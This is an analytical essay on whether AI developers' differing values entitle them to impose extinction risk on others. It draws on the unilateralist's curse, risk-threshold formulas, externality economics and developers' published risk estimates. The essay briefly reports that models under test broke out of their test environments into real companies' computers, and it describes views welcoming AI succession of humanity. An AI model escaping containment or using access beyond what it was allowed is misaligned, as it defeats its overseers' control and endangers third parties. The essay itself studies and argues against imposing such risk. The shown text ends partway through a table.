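# Value Differences Among AI Developers and the Imposition of Extinction Risk on Others

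## The argument and the situation it addresses

AI researchers had argued for years over whether their technology could end in human extinction, and in September 2026 the question reached the general public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced his resignation on the social platform X. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Superintelligence means AI that outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task, and "self-improving" refers to AI that does the research needed to build its own successors.

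This resignation differed from earlier ones of its kind because people still employed at Anthropic agreed with it. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance, as his personal view, above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was writing for himself, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes that qualification, but some other reports omit it. Marks also said that more senior employees were more concerned.

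Coxon objected both to the danger and to who was deciding. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. That objection can hold even if nobody at the companies is careless or wicked. Developers, meaning the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI systems, may weigh safety, speed, longer lives and the interests of future generations differently from one another and from the rest of the world. Value pluralism here means that reasonable people weigh these goods differently. How a person weighs them determines their acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. According to the argument set out below, many different thresholds are reasonable, but none of them entitles a developer to run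 the risk with other people's lives.

### What developers have said about the odds

The published figures do not all measure the same thing. Insiders call a person's estimate a "p(doom)", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some of them and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". A year later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described Amodei's range of 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a stronger claim than his 2025 answer made.

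Most of the other statements in the table come from ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a campaign group's dated list of quotations.

| Speaker and date | Outcome | Chance | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, June 2011 | Human extinction | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2023 | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10% to 25% | None stated | ControlAI |
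| Elon Musk, xAI, February 2025 | "annihilation" | 20% | None stated | ControlAI |
| Elon Musk, March 2025 | Killer robots "annihilating humanity" (a senator's phrase) | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |
| Sundar Pichai, Google, June 2025 | p(doom), undefined | "actually pretty high" | None stated | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None stated | Axios |
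| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Next decade | Nolan |

Legg, Musk and Hubinger were talking about human extinction. Amodei's wording could also describe a disaster that most people survive. Pichai gave no number and was hopeful on balance, because he expects humanity to work together if the danger becomes clear enough.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said what level of extinction risk he would reject but has not estimated the risk himself. In September 2026 he said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable", and that he did not know how anyone could arrive at such a figure, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*,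 summarises him as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would pause or stop development if he had to. Such a threshold constrains a company only if somebody there is prepared to say whether the risk exceeds it, even though Altman's position sounds like the strictest of any chief executive's. Two days later he returned to looser language, warning of two ways that progress "could go very badly", as Scribner (2026) discusses in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*.

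Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same month, expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. To cover such cases, this report defines "extinction-level risk" as a chance that an action kills all or nearly all humans, or permanently takes away their control of the future. The definition also covers the "similarly bad outcomes" that Marks had in mind, but Amodei's "really, really badly" might or might not qualify.

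These numbers are all subjective estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives 10% to 20% himself and told CNN that anybody who produces such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing them directly, since definitions, time spans and conditions vary. A 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, provides a little evidence beyond the well-known names. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, so a one-in-ten estimate is not peculiar to Anthropic. Such an estimate may also express ignorance more than knowledge. Axios remarks that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty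 about something without precedent. The same article adds that almost nobody would accept those odds from an aeroplane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

### The argument in five steps

1. Building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, exposes everyone to a non-trivial chance of death.
2. The people exposed have not agreed to it.
3. Reasonable value differences give each person latitude over their own life. They do not give anyone authority over the lives of others.
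4. Neither the benefits of AI, nor the conduct of rivals, nor agreement among developers supplies that authority.
5. So no developer is entitled to impose the risk, and remedies must answer to the people exposed to it.

The argument depends on an unstated assumption that putting someone at serious risk of death requires their agreement or an adequate substitute for it. Without this assumption, the fifth step does not follow from the first four.

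Step 1 concerns risk imposition, which means exposing someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on the people he passed. A high p(doom) is not enough to establish this step, because figures like Hubinger's are estimates of the risk from AI as a whole, while the argument is about what each developer does. A company could accept that the total risk is 10% and say that its own work adds little to it, or even lowers it. The section "Extinction risk as a cost that falls on other people" covers how companies create the risk and other people bear it. "Disagreement about values compared with disagreement about the odds" covers when a dispute between developers comes from estimation error, a mistake about how likely or how bad an outcome is, and when it comes from caring about different things.

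The people in step 2 are third parties, meaning anyone who is exposed to the risk but takes no part in the decision to take it. That is nearly everyone alive, including people who have never used an AI system. Getting all of them to agree is not feasible, so the question is whether an institution could agree on their behalf, which "Who could consent on behalf of everyone" examines.

A remark by Musk illustrates step 3. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, since "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". This is an eccentric attitude to his own death and entirely his business, but it does not license exposing a stranger who feels otherwise to the risk. The same is true of more developed views. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wrote in June 2025 that AIs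 would probably take humanity's place if humans died out, and that this would be bad for existing people without being "a total moral catastrophe". Someone can believe that sincerely, after careful thought, and still have no standing to act on it at the expense of people who do not. "The right not to be put at risk" tests whether any right is strong enough to support step 3 without forbidding ordinary life.

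Most of the defences developers offer conflict with step 4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He warns that holding back would deprive humanity of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though he also calls building too fast reckless and wants the pace to slow. Coxon described similar reasoning among his former colleagues, who he says understand the danger and stay in the race because they expect no rival to act as responsibly. "Two defences: benefits for all and rivals who would build anyway" discusses both replies, along with the view of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who went to work at Anthropic, that no private company should hold this power. "Why a bargain among developers leaves everyone else out" covers agreement among developers separately, because a pact to slow down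 could reduce the danger and still give outsiders no say in how much of it remains.

Step 5 claims that no developer is entitled to impose the risk and that remedies must be accountable to everyone exposed to it. The second claim does not follow automatically from the first, because it adds a view about who is owed redress. Someone could accept the first and still think that the right response is a regulator who answers to voters in one country. The sections "Liability: making developers pay for the risk" and "Regulation, court orders and international duties" test the available remedies against the second claim's standard, and the latter covers a lawsuit from November 2026. "What the argument establishes" then assesses what remains of the five steps.

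### Doubts about the first step

Many people who know the technology well reject step 1 or would weaken it considerably. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He disputes claims about recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He grants that models are already superhuman at mathematics and software engineering. But he thinks they remain weak at intuition and creativity, and that human decisions about how to build models and allocate resources will keep slowing the loop, so it will yield far less than insiders expect.

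In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. They still regard AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously enough to want to measure it. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They consider alignment one defence among several, and think resilience, society's capacity to withstand shocks, is the neglected one. Two of the three had already objected to treating AI as akin to a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First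 Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

As a reply to step 1, this gives reasons to think that more obstacles stand between capable AI and everyone's death than the forecasters allow, but it does not deny the step. How much it should lower the odds depends on which obstacles matter. Hospitals and drug regulators that take years to adopt a new tool will certainly delay its benefits, but it is much less clear that they would delay a system that was working against people and did not need anyone to adopt it.

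Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, objects more to the attention extinction risk receives than to estimates of its probability. He writes that existential risk "deserves some attention", but that a fixation on apocalypse distracts from harms that are already happening and benefits anyone who opposes the proven ways of handling a disruptive technology. He credits the 10% figure to the researcher who resigned, but it was Hubinger's. His examples of current harms include the American military's over-reliance on AI targeting in Iran, which he says led to the bombing of an elementary school and the deaths of more than 100 children, and chatbots that encouraged people to kill themselves. These harms are strong reasons to regulate AI now, but they provide little evidence about how likely extinction is.

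Sceptics see the warnings as advertising that makes the products seem all-powerful, as Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'*, and some critics add that the two market leaders want regulation that would protect their position. Coxon's case fits this theory badly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering also fits badly. It warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, whereas a company using the danger to sell its products would be expected to emphasise it. This is modest evidence, because companies have legal reasons for the wording of a prospectus. People who give such warnings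 sincerely can also be wrong. Lambert takes Coxon's good faith for granted but thinks that life inside the labs distorts judgement.

Both camps agree that today's systems could not cause human extinction. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI is not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Those who accept step 1 are concerned about the systems developers plan to build next. They point to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and got into real companies' computers. These incidents show that developers do not reliably control the systems they already have, but the two sides disagree about how far such failures are from causing extinction.

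### If the risk is far smaller

Suppose the true chance is one in ten thousand. With some eight billion people alive, the expected death toll (the probability multiplied by the number who would die) is still 800,000, compared with 800 million at 10%. That total makes the risk look intolerable, but for any one person, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death is within the range of risks that people routinely impose on one another by driving. Steps 2 and 3 are unaffected because they do not mention the size of the risk. The weak point is the unstated assumption that imposing the risk requires consent, since requiring consent for every small risk would forbid nearly everything, a difficulty philosophers call the paralysis problem. Exposing others to a risk stops requiring their permission at some probability between one in ten and one in a billion, but the five steps do not include a threshold.

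Much of the argument also applies to disasters short of extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still accuses the companies of disregarding public safety by giving unpredictable agents hacking tools and letting them run unsupervised for days. Lambert takes AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously, and wants labs punished for crimes they commit unintentionally. The victims of such events would not have agreed to the risk, just as people have not agreed to the risk of extinction. But redress would be more feasible after a smaller disaster, because survivors could bring claims and a solvent company might remain to pay them.

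Even if the true risk were zero, some complaint against the developers would remain. A man who aims a gun he believes is loaded at a stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger, even if the gun turns out to be empty. If a company's leaders believe their work has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and they go ahead, they are in something like his position whatever the real odds. The complaint is about what they were willing to do to other people. The public would have less to fear than if the danger were real, and a court would probably have weaker grounds to act.

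## Disagreement about values compared with disagreement about the odds

Suppose one company builds a superintelligent system while a rival that could also build it refuses. One may think a catastrophe is unlikely while the other thinks it quite likely. Or they may agree about the odds but disagree about whether the potential benefits justify the risk. An outsider would see the same behavior in both cases. The difference matters because evidence can correct a mistake about the odds, but a company that simply minds extinction less than its rival does has not made that kind of mistake.

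### The unilateralist's curse

The standard analysis of such situations is about mistakes in judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that it would bring a net benefit and goes ahead, and the global temperature falls by almost a degree. They call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the act happens more often than it should, because only the party with the most favourable judgement has to choose it.

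Their model has N agents, all of whom want only to serve the common good. Each can carry out some initiative whose true value, V\*, is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows V\*. Each agent has an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V\* is negative, a single agent wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V\*). The initiative stays undone only if all N agents get it right, so the probability that somebody acts is

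P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

If errors in the agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an initiative has a true value of −1, one agent alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. None of them is selfish, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead, and it tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and overpays.

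Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the excess would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. They describe three ways of doing this.

- **Collective deliberation.** The agents share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope that they will come to agree.
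- **Meta-rationality.** Each agent corrects her own estimate without consulting anybody. Her decision makes a difference only when everyone else has decided against, so she asks what the initiative is probably worth given that hers is the most favourable estimate in the group. In the paper's worked example a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but one of two agents should require at least 0.54, and one of four should require 1.
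- **Moral deference.** Each agent keeps her own opinion but lets the group, or some agreed member of it, decide. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". She might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, act only if she thinks a majority would approve.

Deference has worked at least once in science. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped their recombinant DNA experiments so they could discuss the dangers together, and they did not resume until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

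### A threshold for acceptable risk

All of this assumes that there is one V\* to be right or wrong about. An endnote in Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, states that the agents "share a single utility function", meaning that they would rank all outcomes identically. AI developers may rank outcomes differently, and a small calculation is enough to account for this.

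Let B be how much better things would be, by a given developer's values, if it builds the system and all goes well. Let L be how much worse they would be if it builds the system and catastrophe follows. Both are differences from what would happen if it did not build. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building is worth it in expectation when the likely gain exceeds the likely loss:

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

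Rearranging gives p < B/(B + L). So the developer's acceptable-risk threshold is

p\* = B/(B + L).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. A developer who thinks the catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as success would be good has a threshold of 2%. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 3 gives 25%. Many people would refuse to reason this way about other people's lives. The formula describes someone willing to trade gains against losses, which is the attitude most favourable to the developers.

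A developer's decision can depend heavily on what it expects to happen if it does not build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments instead of companies, and there too each side's choice depends on whether the harm from an AI catastrophe outweighs what it expects to gain from racing. The paper finds that when two rivals are nearly level, both can rationally pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the unilateralist's curse to the race and reaches a grimmer result. If a developer believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to build first. Fear of extinction can therefore lead a company to hurry rather than hold back if it expects someone careless to build the system otherwise.

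This also makes it hard to infer real developers' thresholds from their conduct. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Anthropic still builds advanced AI. Either his threshold is above 25%, or he thinks the danger would be nearly as great if Anthropic stopped.

### Two groups of five developers

Suppose the true risk is 5% and any one of five developers could build the system alone. In the first case, all five have a threshold of 2% but misjudge the risk. In the second, all five know the risk is 5% but have different thresholds.

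| Developer | First case: estimate of the risk (threshold 2%) | Builds? | Second case: threshold (risk 5%) | Builds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Yes | 0.1% | No |
| 2 | 3% | No | 1% | No |
| 3 | 5% | No | 2% | No |
| 4 | 7% | No | 10% | Yes |
| 5 | 9% | No | 25% | Yes |

In the first case, Developer 1 builds because of an estimation error. If the five developers share their evidence and agree on the average of their estimates, 5%, the risk is above the threshold they all accept, and Developer 1 stops. Developer 1 is better off by its own values, because the project had an expected loss one and a half times the size of B.

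Pooling estimates relies on their errors being independent. Five companies that hire from the same small circle, read the same papers and have the same commercial reasons for optimism could all guess 1% when the risk is higher, and averaging their guesses would not correct the error.

In the second case, the developers have nothing to pool. Developers 4 and 5 know all the facts when they proceed, and by their own values they are right to. For Developer 5, who thinks a catastrophe is only three times as bad as success is good, the gamble has an expected gain of 0.8 B. The meta-rational correction would not help either, because learning that it is the most permissive of the five tells Developer 5 nothing new about the risk, although it might make Developer 5 hesitate for other reasons.

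A vote would stop Developers 4 and 5, by three to two. In the first case, deferring to the group got Developer 1 more of what it wanted. But Developers 4 and 5 would have to give up something that they want and have not misjudged, so they would need a reason to defer other than the fallibility of their own judgement.

The result would also depend heavily on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents are unable to act only because they judged the initiative a bad idea and never developed the means. If Developers 1 and 2 had stayed out of the industry for that reason, the remaining three would approve the project by two to one. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour, while nearly all of the millions affected are opposed. They suggest that it might be morally better to count everybody, but leave the question open.

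The word "curse" also fits the second case less well. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noticed that once the agents' values differ, the model no longer implies that the act happens more often than it should. "Too often" requires a standard, and Developer 5's decision meets its own standard exactly. Anyone who says Developer 5 should not have built must therefore appeal to something outside the model, such as a moral claim held by the people it put at risk.

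### Why more developers means a more permissive decision

The number of developers matters even if they are no more reckless on average than before. Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and that each of n developers draws one independently. The chance that all n thresholds fall below some level x is (x/10%)^n, and from this it follows that the highest of them is, on average,

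10% × n/(n + 1).

The expected threshold for a single developer is 5%. The expected highest threshold rises to 6.7% with two developers, 8.3% with five and 9.1% with ten, while the average threshold stays at 5%. If the true risk is also 5%, a single developer has an even chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one of five does so is 97%.

Requiring unanimity would instead give the decision to the most cautious party. The lowest of five such thresholds is 1.7% on average, and it approaches zero as more parties are added. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. Developers might bargain their way to a compromise between the two extremes.

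Research into the risk helps when developers disagree because they misread the odds. In the original model, halving the typical error cuts the chance that one of five agents wrongly acts from 58% to 11%. But research does not narrow the differences between developers' risk thresholds, and it may even make permissive developers more willing to proceed if they learn that the risk is 5% when they had feared 15%.

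### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was spending a year at OpenAI working on safety when he published *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true theory of quantum gravity and the nature of consciousness. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

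Some readers took this for an estimate of the danger. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was not one, and then gave an estimate that happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He also put the chance of existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

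The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that if a company finds a 2% risk of extinction acceptable for one model, it would presumably accept the same risk for each later model, and its competitors would do the same. After a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction after n releases is 1 − 0.98^n. That is 18% after ten releases and passes 50% at the 35th, which five developers would reach with seven releases each.

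The risks may not be independent. If the world survives one model, a second model of similar ability probably adds much less than another 2%, and most of the danger may come from a few large jumps in capability. Even so, Häggström's warning applies to anyone who accepts the same level of risk again with each release. Someone who will accept 2% in total, spread over 35 equally dangerous releases, can allow each of them only about 0.06%. No developer can keep to such a total alone, because its rivals' releases also count toward it.

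Häggström says his own Faust parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages, but he does not give a figure. He also says that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

### What developers value differently

People who agree about every probability can still differ over how many people count. By Häggström's arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If one also counts the 10^16 people who might otherwise live on Earth in future, a figure he takes from Bostrom, it amounts to 10 billion, more than a million times as many. Future generations would also enjoy what AI made possible, so counting them raises B as well as L, and someone who cares about them need not be cautious. But a delay of some decades would do them little harm, while it would harm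 people alive today much more if AI could have lengthened their lives. Someone who cares mainly about the living therefore has a reason to hurry.

Aaronson's definition includes knowledge, which some people would risk almost nothing to gain. The most radical difference, though, is over whether human extinction would be so bad.

Google co-founder Larry Page thinks that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Most of the detail comes from Elon Musk, who quarrelled with Page about it in 2015. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says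 OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk had a reason to make the exchange sound stark, because he was telling the jury why he had helped to found OpenAI (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

Richard Sutton's views are better documented. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward, and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he told Jacobin, arguing that human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". He has since become a developer himself, co-founding Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

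For someone who thinks like this, L may be small. If machine successors would preserve most of what matters, so that their takeover is only a third as bad as success is good, p\* is 75%. If nothing of value would be lost, no probability of human extinction is too high. The essayist David Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in the Wall Street Journal, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as calling their view "a niche position" with some influential believers. But where anyone can act alone, the few people willing to accept the most risk have a disproportionate effect.

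Sutton thinks succession by AI is inevitable and encourages people to feel good about it, but he also gives a reason not to act on that view unilaterally. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that change ought to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. Someone can welcome succession and still believe that no company should force it on people who don't welcome it.

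### The record of people who acted alone

Many people in history have defied the majority and been right. The LessWrong essay lists Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that a general principle of conformity would only add to the many pressures to conform that people already face.

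Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Their principle, they grant, would apparently have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, and in the 2013 version they admit an embarrassing implication for Galileo. They suggest that people may remember successes better than failures, such as an Australian landowner's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in 1859, which started a plague. Past societies may also have been so deferential that a push towards acting alone did them good. In the 2013 version they add that humanity may simply have been lucky, because all those separate ventures may have amounted to one big bet on science and innovation that succeeded.

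The record is especially weak evidence about extinction, because no one would be left to look back on a gamble that had caused it. Every surviving society will therefore find that its gambles turned out tolerably well. Most of the heroes on the list also did something unlike what AI developers do. Tubman and Petrov took personal risks to protect people from a danger that others had created, rather than exposing strangers to a chance of death for the sake of a larger benefit.

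Aaronson makes a better comparison when he asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release cars and electric power on the world. Cars kill bystanders, yet few people would now wish that every inventor had waited for permission. He also warns that restraint can backfire. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but he thinks they drove it towards fossil fuels and climate change.

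AI differs from cars in the chance to correct mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the curse in theory but argues that institutions usually keep it in check. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse becomes serious where there are no such safeguards, and suggests looking for it in unlikely but enormous disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He writes that future AI fits all three descriptions. This seems the right way to limit his objection, which is a good argument for letting people act alone when others can undo the damage, because extinction is the clearest case in which nobody can.

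### Facts inside the values

A sceptic could accept all of this but object that the second case of five developers hardly ever occurs, because most people who seem to differ about values really differ about facts. This objection is a strong one. Page reportedly expected AI to bring utopia, and according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* he has argued that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if people leave digital minds free, which is a forecast. When Sutton says that consciousness can go on without human bodies, he assumes that his machines would be conscious, and he might think their victory a disaster if they turned out to feel nothing. His argument that succession is inevitable also consists of predictions: no single authority will govern the world, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent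 beings will gain power in the end.

Aaronson's case for going ahead likewise depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI. He also doubts that a very intelligent being could easily have worthless goals, which makes sharing the planet with one less frightening. After reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would be fatal, he wrote on his blog that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and ought to update his views. Such an update could lead him to oppose building AI even if his values and the level of risk he would accept stayed the same.

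This happens because forecasts go into B and L in the formula, as well as into p. A sensible test is to ask what finding would change a developer's mind. If the developer can name one, at least part of the dispute is factual, and the developer has a duty to look for the answer before it builds. If it says it would proceed whatever the finding, the dispute is about values.

Some disagreement would almost certainly remain after the test. No experiment will show how much a person who might be born in a thousand years counts compared with someone who is ill now, or how much understanding the Big Bang is worth. The sceptic's point still matters, because calling a view a matter of values makes it sound like something others have to respect, and a company that has merely misjudged the odds could claim that respect for its mistake.

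Self-interest can look like either kind of disagreement. Bostrom and colleagues set it aside in an endnote to the 2013 version because their agents care only about the common good. A company that counts its own profits as B and its own ruin as L can reach a very high threshold without an unusual view of what matters.

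## Extinction risk as a cost that falls on other people

Economists expect a company to weigh its own profits against its own losses, and in most trades this does little harm. A baker, for example, pays for the flour and loses customers who dislike the bread. But some activities have externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who choose the activity, and a company that weighs only its own profits and losses ignores them. The risk of extinction from AI is an externality, and it can lead a developer to take too much risk even if it knows the odds exactly.

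### Pigou's account

The standard analysis of costs that fall on other people comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*. He compared what an investor gains by investing a little more with what everybody together gains from it. The two gains differ when a seller serving a paying customer also helps or harms outsiders, and nobody can make the outsiders pay for the help or the seller pay for the harm. Smoke from a factory chimney, for example, dirties the neighbours' washing, damages buildings and forces people to spend more on artificial light. The factory owner pays for the coal but not for these other costs, so he burns more coal than he would if he paid for both.

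Pigou's factory owner can harm his neighbours without being wicked or misinformed. He and his customers can't solve the problem by rewriting their contract, because the neighbours are not party to it. Similarly, a developer and its users can agree on prices and privacy without changing the risk to someone who has never used the product. Pigou wanted the state to tax harmful activities and subsidise helpful ones. His examples include Britain's petrol duty, which paid for the roads that motor cars wore out. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) questioned this approach, and economists associate Coase with a different remedy, bargaining between the parties.

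### The developer's choice and society's

Let x be the speed at which a developer moves, and p(x) the probability that its work causes an extinction-level catastrophe. Speed leaves less time for testing, so p(x) rises with x. Let G(x) be the expected gains to everyone, and L the loss to everyone if the catastrophe happens. If society could choose as a single person, it would pick the speed that maximises

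G(x) − p(x) × L.

The developer receives only a share of the gains, a, and bears only a share of the loss, s. It picks the speed that maximises

a × G(x) − p(x) × s × L.

Dividing this by a does not change which speed comes out best, and it makes the comparison easier:

G(x) − p(x) × (s/a) × L.

So the developer behaves as society would if the catastrophe were s/a times as bad as it is. If s equals a, the two choose the same speed. If s is smaller than a, the developer goes faster and accepts a higher p. At society's preferred speed, going slightly faster would add as much to the expected loss as to the gains, but the developer still benefits from speeding up because it bears a smaller share of the extra loss than it receives of the extra gains.

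The function p(x) is the same for both, which means the developer has made no estimation error. It doesn't need unusual values either.

### The sum in dollars

Economists price L by what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That is roughly the figure for the United States, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones used it to work out how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, according to the investment blog post *preventing the terminator scenario*.

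Even at a deliberately low value of $1.25 million per life, an eighth of the American figure, eight billion lives are worth $10,000 trillion. A 1% risk of losing them has an expected cost of $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual economic output.

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. Limited liability means its shareholders can lose no more than that. A 1% chance of losing it all costs them $17.5 billion in expectation, about one part in 5,700 of the cost to everybody. If lives were valued at the American price, the shareholders' part would be one in 46,000.

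Suppose a company of that size can choose among four schedules for building a new system, and it knows the profits and probabilities for each. These figures are invented.

| Schedule | Chance of catastrophe | Profit | Company's expected loss | Company's net gain | Everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 0.01% | $80 billion | $0.2 billion | $79.8 billion | $1 trillion |
| Slow | 0.1% | $100 billion | $1.8 billion | $98.2 billion | $10 trillion |
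| Fast | 1% | $200 billion | $17.5 billion | $182.5 billion | $100 trillion |
| Very fast | 5% | $300 billion | $87.5 billion | $212.5 billion | $500 trillion |

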